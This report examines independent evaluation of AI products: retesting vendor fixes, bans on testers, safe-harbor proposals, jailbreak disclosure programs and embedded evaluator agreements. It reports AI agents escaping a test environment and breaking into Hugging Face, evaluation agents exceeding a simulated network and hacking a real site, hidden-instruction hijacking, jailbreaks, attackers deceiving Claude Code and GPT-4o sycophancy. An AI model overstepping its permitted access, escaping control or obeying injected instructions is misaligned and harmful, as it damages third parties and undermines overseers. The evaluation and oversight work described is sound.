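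Vendors can make such disputes easier to settle by saying what they consider a fair test before they see the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) partly does this for frontier models. It says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and it recommends ways to design valid tests.

### "We have since updated the product"

An OpenAI spokesperson said that an earlier study of ChatGPT's medical advice had used an older version and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Vendors can say this about almost any published study of a closed product, and it may well be true each time, because they usually release new versions faster than researchers can get a paper through review.

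The reply is a good answer to a customer who wants to know whether today's product still has the fault, provided the vendor can show that the update removed it. It doesn't address findings about what happened to earlier customers or how the vendor tests its products. For example, restoring the older GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but it didn't give OpenAI the release test for sycophancy it had lacked. The phrase "some of the problems" also doesn't specify which ones remain.

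The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. When a vendor claims a fix, it could give them much of what they need by naming the old and new versions, saying which part of the served system it changed and when, and publishing its results from before and after the change with the number of runs. It could also let the evaluator run the attack on both versions side by side for a few weeks.

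To retest a fix, the evaluator should repeat the original inputs first and then try new variants that the vendor has never seen. The retest should cover every place where customers use the product. It should also include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a security test but be useless. One retest isn't enough, because a later update may undo the fix.

Suppose a hidden instruction fooled an agent in 40 of 100 attempts before an update and in none of 20 afterwards. If the success rate were still 40%, the chance of 20 failures would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the rate has almost certainly fallen. But the 95% Wilson interval for the new rate still runs from 0% to 16%. At 16%, if 1,000 customers' agents read a page containing the instruction, it would fool about 160 of them. If the attack failed in all 300 of 300 attempts after the update, the upper limit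 would fall to about 1.3%.

### Closed accounts, lost access and lawsuits

In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results and again after he returned with a new account, according to an article he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for IEEE Spectrum. At about the same time, Midjourney added a term that forbade customers from trying to violate other people's intellectual property rights. The company has an interest in stopping people who want pirated images, but a tester has to ask for the same images to find out whether the product will make them.

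In September 2024, after releasing its o1 models, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who asked about the models' hidden reasoning. The emails said that they had broken the company's policies and could lose access. The models reason at length before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed AI bug bounty programs at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing. OpenAI had said at the launch that it hid the full reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring it.

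Vendors sometimes cut off each other's access. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which accepts OpenAI's general point but lets Anthropic decide which uses count as evaluation and which as competition.

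Social media research offers a clearer precedent for lawsuits than AI testing does. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the nonprofit published research on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of collecting data improperly and driving away advertisers. In March 2024, after months of litigation, a federal judge dismissed the suit, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

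### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. The newspaper's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the departures and told CBS News that an internal investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information and violated company policy (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers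 it says mishandled sensitive information*).

Two of the three safety team members OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. The third, program manager Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. Forlini (2026) collected these accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* and reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

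Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Nobody disputes the dismissals or Korbak's role as METR's contact. The public evidence does not establish that any of the three gave METR something they were not allowed to share, or that OpenAI punished them for helping an evaluator. OpenAI may be unable to publish the details without exposing the same sensitive information or the employees' private affairs. But invited evaluators depend on staff who will answer awkward questions, and staff who don't know what they are allowed to share may say less.

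In their letter, the three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The company has not ended its work with METR, which was one of four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It is harder to judge whether the dismissals led OpenAI to reduce auditors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, but nothing public connects those restrictions to the dismissals.

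### Vendors' reasons for caution

Attackers sometimes pose as researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, after telling the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive tests. A vendor that sees only hostile prompts can't easily tell an attacker from an honest evaluator.

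Competitors can also use a model's answers to train their own models. A big evaluation saves thousands of prompts and answers, which is also what a competitor would collect. This risk justifies limiting the volume of requests or asking who is sending them more than it justifies punishing someone for publishing a few hundred results.

Tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases on August 4, both involving invited evaluators measuring its models' hacking skills. In one, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the models' cybersecurity filters. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but some also used real accounts and services outside it. The institute identified 19 events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The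 institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible cause. The test began on July 25. The institute noticed the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

In the other case, the security company Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of a made-up target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the people affected were told. The company found no impact beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

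OpenAI responded by promising to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and how it sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping them. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, draws on workshops that took a similar approach, matching types of access with the risks they create. Both August cases involved special configurations that ordinary customers can't get. The cases justify strict controls on evaluations with reduced safeguards, but are weak grounds for closing the account of someone who tests the public product on their own web pages.

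## What would a safe harbor protect, and who offers one?

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access if they stay within set limits. Several AI vendors have offered one to people who look for conventional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. People who study how an agent behaves usually get much less, often just an email address or the chance to apply for a private program.

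### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. One of its 23 co-authors was Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney had banned. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbor, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

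Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), give up any claim that the researcher bypassed technical access controls, and waive its own terms where they forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. GitHub makes similar promises to participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to make such promises for research on any behavior the companies' usage policies forbid, including jailbreaks.

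A company could keep all these promises and still close the researcher's account. Under the proposed technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt the company's interests.

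To separate researchers from attackers, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organization would give its researchers traceable API keys and be responsible for any misuse.

A vendor that wanted to keep that decision could ask researchers to register their studies in advance, listing their affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the vendor's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, had kept to the plan and had followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

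In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and, if they came across other people's data, stop testing and report it. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A vendor can easily replace the tested version of an agent in that time.

### What developers offered then, and what they offer now

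Longpre and colleagues also reviewed seven developers' policies as they stood in early 2024.

| Developer | Safe harbor in early 2024 | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus some model safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with good faith judged by Anthropic alone | None found |
| Meta | Security research, with good faith judged by Meta alone | None found |
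| Cohere | None, but its policy allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately | None found |
| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the wording left some doubt about what was covered. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't check whether the vendors had other reasons for the suspensions.

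More than two years later, most vendors' disclosure programs still treat security flaws separately from bad model behavior. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Both writers work in AI safety research and would benefit from better reporting channels, but anyone can check the exclusions in the vendors' policies.

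Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. It promises not to take legal action over research that Anthropic, "in our sole determination", considers to be in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to this kind of condition in 2024 because a vendor could withdraw the protection when it disliked a result.

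Testers in Anthropic's program must also create their accounts with an email address from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for others, and label every request with their username. The labels make software bugs easier to investigate, but they are a problem for behavioral evaluations because the vendor could treat labeled requests differently. Testers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw to the public or any third party, although they may report similar flaws to other companies.

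Anthropic has looser rules for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 than for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. For chemical and biological jailbreaks, researchers have to apply to a private program and sign an NDA that covers even flaws Anthropic has fixed.

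OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers some harmful behavior by agents but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can apply to a private program that pays up to $50,000 for jailbreaks related to biology and requires an NDA (OpenAI, 2026). In announcing these programs, OpenAI did not promise to keep participants' accounts open or to refrain from legal action, as a safe harbor would.

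### One flaw in several products

An evaluator who finds that hidden text on a web page can hijack one company's agent may suspect that the same attack works on five others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by more than 30 researchers, including Longpre, proposes a reporting system for such cases. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the paper's recommendations.

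Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, adapted from software security, that helps a vendor reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. Vendors would adopt legal and technical safe harbors. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them. Without such a center, people either email a vendor privately and may never hear back, or post the flaw on social media.

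*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a tool for reporting AI flaws. It has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all, and it suggests which vendors, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. Filing separate reports with a dozen organizations could take a day or more. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it, so for now it mainly helps people write a good report.

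For a closed agent, the report should also include the version details and the number of runs. Otherwise a vendor might test a newer version, fail to reproduce the flaw and close the case.

### Where the comparison with software security fails

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and helped arrange publication after a limited period of secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI, partly so that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

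This model works well for a flaw in an agent's login system, because the vendor can usually reproduce the flaw and fix it. It works less well for intermittent behavior. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report of an agent hijacking only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps out flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that could still affect many customers. Chance can also decide whether a report qualifies. In 20 attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 24% chance of reaching the threshold, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 13% chance of missing it. Vendors could reduce both problems by asking for a minimum number of runs and weighing the success rate against the harm.

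Vendors and researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Google argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are therefore unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since other classes may still work after one is blocked, as Perplexity's repeated fixes to Comet suggest. If a jailbreak still works after 90 days, publishing the exact prompt could help attackers. The researcher could instead publish the success rate and the type of harm, and give the prompt only to vendors and other evaluators.

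Secrecy is much harder to justify for a finding of bias than for a security flaw. If a shopping agent recommends more expensive loans to customers with certain names, publishing that fact gives attackers little they can use, while a 90-day delay leaves customers unwarned. Disclosure rules written for security flaws would slow down research on bias without making anyone much safer.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

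In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorizes good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This covers more than security flaws and probably includes bias or an agent that overpays. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make the system, or its users, safer.

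A company that adopts the text promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. It also exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith, provided they ask and the company has the information.

The protection covers research on an AI system the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports the work while the program is active. It is unclear whether this covers a study that finds nothing to report, or one still running when the company ends its program. The definition of good faith may exclude conduct such as demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data, damaging systems unnecessarily or copying the system to build a competitor.

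The text contains no commitment about accounts. A researcher could argue that a ban contradicts the exemption from the terms of service, but only after losing access. The text is therefore close to the legal safe harbor from 2024 but does not include the technical one.

In separate guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. The standard text contains neither rule and doesn't name anyone who would settle a dispute.

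Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, but its older security safe harbor is on by default for new programs. Adopters get a badge on their program pages, but there appears to be no public list of adopters. HackerOne's launch announcement named customers, including Anthropic, but did not identify any as adopters. Anthropic's May 2026 policy record does not mark its program as covered by the AI safe harbor.

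### What legislators have done

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observed in their 2024 memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety research. State legislatures haven't either. In August 2026, disclose.io, which promotes safe disclosure of security flaws, reviewed ten measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The measures regulate large AI developers, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. Several include good-faith protections for company statements or employee whistleblowers, but these do not cover independent testing.

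Connecticut's law comes closest to helping because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, so an authorized test is not one of the attacks a developer must plan for. But the developer can still treat the test as misuse and block it. California now has a channel for the public to report critical AI safety incidents to the state, but its law lacks the safe harbor that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discussed favorably six months before the law took effect.

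A voluntary draft guide from NIST, the federal standards agency, recommends a safe harbor for outside safety researchers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, does not include one. It would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the subjects it covers. Depending on how courts read that provision, it could prevent a state from requiring vendors to offer a safe harbor.

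### Three studies of a shopping agent

Suppose one researcher tries 300 jailbreaks to make a shopping agent buy illegal goods. A second opens 200 accounts under different names to see whether the agent recommends different products to different people. A third sends the agent to a real retailer's website to see how often it buys the wrong item.

| Scheme | Jailbreak study | Bias audit with 200 accounts | Test on a retailer's website |
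|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, if the vendor adopts it | Legal and account protection | Probably both, if the researcher registers every account | Both, but only from the vendor |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor, if the vendor adopts it | Legal protection | Probably legal protection | Legal protection, but only from the vendor |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Out of scope, with a separate program for some cyber jailbreaks | Out of scope | Covers only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code |
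| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Out of scope, with a private program for biology | Not listed, but OpenAI may consider it | May qualify if it shows plausible and material harm |

The jailbreak study fits the 2024 proposal best because the researcher can register one account and a list of forbidden topics. HackerOne's text would protect the researcher from a lawsuit, but an automated filter could still end the study after the first dozen prompts.

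Registering the bias audit's 200 accounts would tell the vendor which ones to leave open, but it could also undermine the audit, which works only if the agent treats them like ordinary customers. An independent body could hold the list and reveal it only if the vendor suspended some of the accounts. The vendor would still have to let the accounts through its checks for fake users, but OpenAI, for example, invites reports of ways around such checks so that it can block them.

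No vendor's promise can give the third researcher permission to use the retailer's website, as HackerOne's text states directly. OpenAI likewise requires tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, to follow third parties' terms. The retailer could still close the researcher's account or block the agent, as Amazon did with Muse. The researcher could get the retailer's permission or test on a copy of the store instead.

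### Objections and replies

Vendors worry that attackers would use a safe harbor as cover. Longpre and colleagues answer that researchers would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, so anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would get no protection. This answer is good for the legal safe harbor but weaker for the technical one, because a later investigation can't stop an attack in progress the way closing an account can. The hackers who told Claude Code in 2025 that they worked for a security company might have tried to register as researchers. Checking institutions and plans in advance would make this harder. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

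Those checks also make it harder for people without an institution to qualify. Under the suggested procedure, account protection would depend on where a researcher works, rather than on the researcher's conduct, as in the legal safe harbor. Southen, an independent artist, might not have qualified, even though his work on Midjourney helped motivate the proposal. Longpre and colleagues would include nonprofits such as EleutherAI among the approved institutions, and disclose.io wants vendors to publish criteria that an unaffiliated person can meet. A nonprofit could sponsor a single study by an outsider, but it would then be responsible for that person's conduct.

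A vendor's promise also doesn't change the criminal law or other people's rights. Some prompts, especially requests for certain images, may be illegal whoever sends them. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance for researchers and, where appropriate, create safe harbors. Even when writing a statute, lawmakers would have to decide how much an unwilling website owner should tolerate. Protection is much easier to justify when an evaluator makes a few ordinary page visits than when an agent places fake orders or, as in Irregular's misconfigured test, breaks into a stranger's site.

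## What access do invited evaluators get, and on what terms?

A safe harbor would let an uninvited evaluator keep testing whatever version the vendor is serving, but it wouldn't provide a working copy of last month's agent or a list of what has changed since. Only the vendor can supply those, so evaluators who want them have to negotiate an agreement. During 2026 a few organizations negotiated far deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI than outsiders usually get, mostly to study how the companies train models and use them internally. None of these agreements is mainly about whether customers receive the version that someone tested.

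### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what evaluators can do with a model from what the company tells them and how long they have.

Black-box access sometimes includes the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal data, such as log probabilities or some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing a response). White-box access gives evaluators the whole model and lets them train it further. At any of these levels, a company can also share a little or a lot of other information, such as details of its training data, deployment settings and internal test results. The time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

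Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a release that depends on the evaluation's results. But whoever decides which updates are minor can misjudge them. OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be fairly subtle.

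Even black-box access can go well beyond what customers get. The company may turn off its filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse requests, so evaluators can see what the model could do without safeguards. It can also lift rate limits that might otherwise keep evaluators from collecting enough runs.

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluating an agent that keeps changing after release raises somewhat different questions, which match the levels only roughly.

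| Question | What would answer it | Lowest level likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the version from March still behave as it did? | Continued access to that exact version | AL1 |
| Did the model change, or only its filters? | Old and new versions, each with the filters on and off | AL1, with special versions |
| What did the vendor change, and when? | Dated records of changes to weights, prompts, filters, routing and harness | AL2 |
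| Do customers get the tested version? | Deployment records, plus checks from ordinary accounts | AL2 |
| What inside the model caused the new behavior? | The weights and activations of both versions | AL3 |

An evaluator could study a model's weights and still not know which version ChatGPT was serving at a given time. For many questions about silent updates, a complete change log would be more useful than the weights.

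The first question in the table requires a fixed checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment. Charnock and colleagues argue that continued access to an old model lets outsiders repeat earlier tests and makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. For an agent, the vendor would also have to save the hidden instructions, filters, router settings and harness, because saved weights alone would not have explained Claude Code's decline in spring 2026.

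Deployment records can also be wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic was sending some requests to misconfigured servers, and it took weeks to understand the problem. An invited evaluator should therefore compare the records with responses from ordinary accounts, preferably ones that the vendor doesn't know about.

Vendors have real security reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or carry what they learn at one company to the next. Attackers could also target the evaluators. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and access limited to what each evaluator needs. These measures take staff time, which could make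 deep access hard for a small vendor to offer.

### The arrangements so far

Researcher access programs provide the least access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected researchers free or subsidized API credits, which reduce the cost of a study but allow only the access that any paying customer has.

Evaluators who test a model before release get more access, but often very little time. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

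To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could see the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the public summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The table compares these programs with METR's larger projects and OpenAI's newest agreements.

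| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Payment or support | Choice of questions | Redaction rights | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programs | Public models through an API | Until the credits run out | Free or subsidized credits | The researcher, within the program's topics | Usually none | By the researcher |
| Government institutes | Selected models, sometimes unreleased or with fewer safeguards | Under a week in one 2025 case | Public funds | Agreed with the company | Vary by agreement | Sometimes a report, sometimes a summary in a system card |
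| METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot | Internal models and private information from four companies | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Model access from the companies | METR | Companies could redact or anonymize their non-public information | No company veto, but companies could leave silently |
| METR's October 2026 review at Anthropic | One section of an internal risk report | A "relatively lightweight" review | None reported | Anthropic's report set the subject | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto it |
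| METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic | Internal research data and about 15 interviews | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | No payment, but free tokens | Anthropic dropped one planned check | Any non-public information | METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | Mainly training, safeguards and internal use | Four months for Apollo | Compute and tools for Apollo | Agreed areas, with some freedom inside them | OpenAI may request redactions from Apollo | Two reports from Apollo, others to vary |

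In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, readers might never learn that the review existed, so a series of published reviews with no redactions is weak evidence that the company never used its veto.

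### Four companies and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then published one report about the industry. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It did not need their approval to publish, although some earlier agreements had required company approval.

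METR is unusually frank about its compromises. It let participants leave without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their information, partly because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Readers therefore know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left.

Those relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator might drop such claims about any company, but readers can't easily tell whether METR held favorable claims to the same standard.

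METR stands by its conclusions and disclosed the redactions that its staff judged highly relevant to them. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have technical expertise, hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally.

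In its best-known project at Anthropic, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

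METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check much of their reasoning. Anthropic said these confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

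Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because competitors would want to know which research methods are working. But an outsider can't tell whether every redaction protected that kind of information, and Anthropic could redact material without METR's agreement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main benchmark estimate put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, while other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean that progress has hardly sped up. Readers who want a narrower range have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

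METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also report that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company split computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split.

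The access still helped METR test what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company was less certain and called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

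METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

An evaluator who reads an agent's change log could likewise compare the vendor's public statements with its private records. The vendor might reasonably redact the wording of a new security filter, but it would find it much harder to argue that revealing the date of the change would help a competitor.

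### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on what each needs, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, welcomes the program but, like NPR, finds that it falls short of what Sam Altman had promised.

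METR's first assessment covers misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which the model earns rewards for successful behavior). Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and inspect records of the model's behavior. It could therefore see how a model changed during training, which no customer can. The agreement does not give METR the same freedom in other runs.

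Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The main question, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo plans two public reports that will include the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo's terms on redaction, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

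Apollo can publish information from interviews with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI when an employee says something mistaken, but it also lets the company withhold a true statement that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere. Employees may already be cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

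Apollo Research calls its freedom to describe these limits "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a similar freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR says they could describe the general scope and terms of the work, while OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Such rights let evaluators tell readers that some evidence is missing, even though they can't supply it.

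Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to study the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire might still find serious problems, but its work deserves less weight than an audit by someone with no commercial interest in the client.

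### What evaluators want

More than 100 people signed the letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and several leaders of evaluation organizations, who would gain work if companies agreed. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
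2. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with employees.
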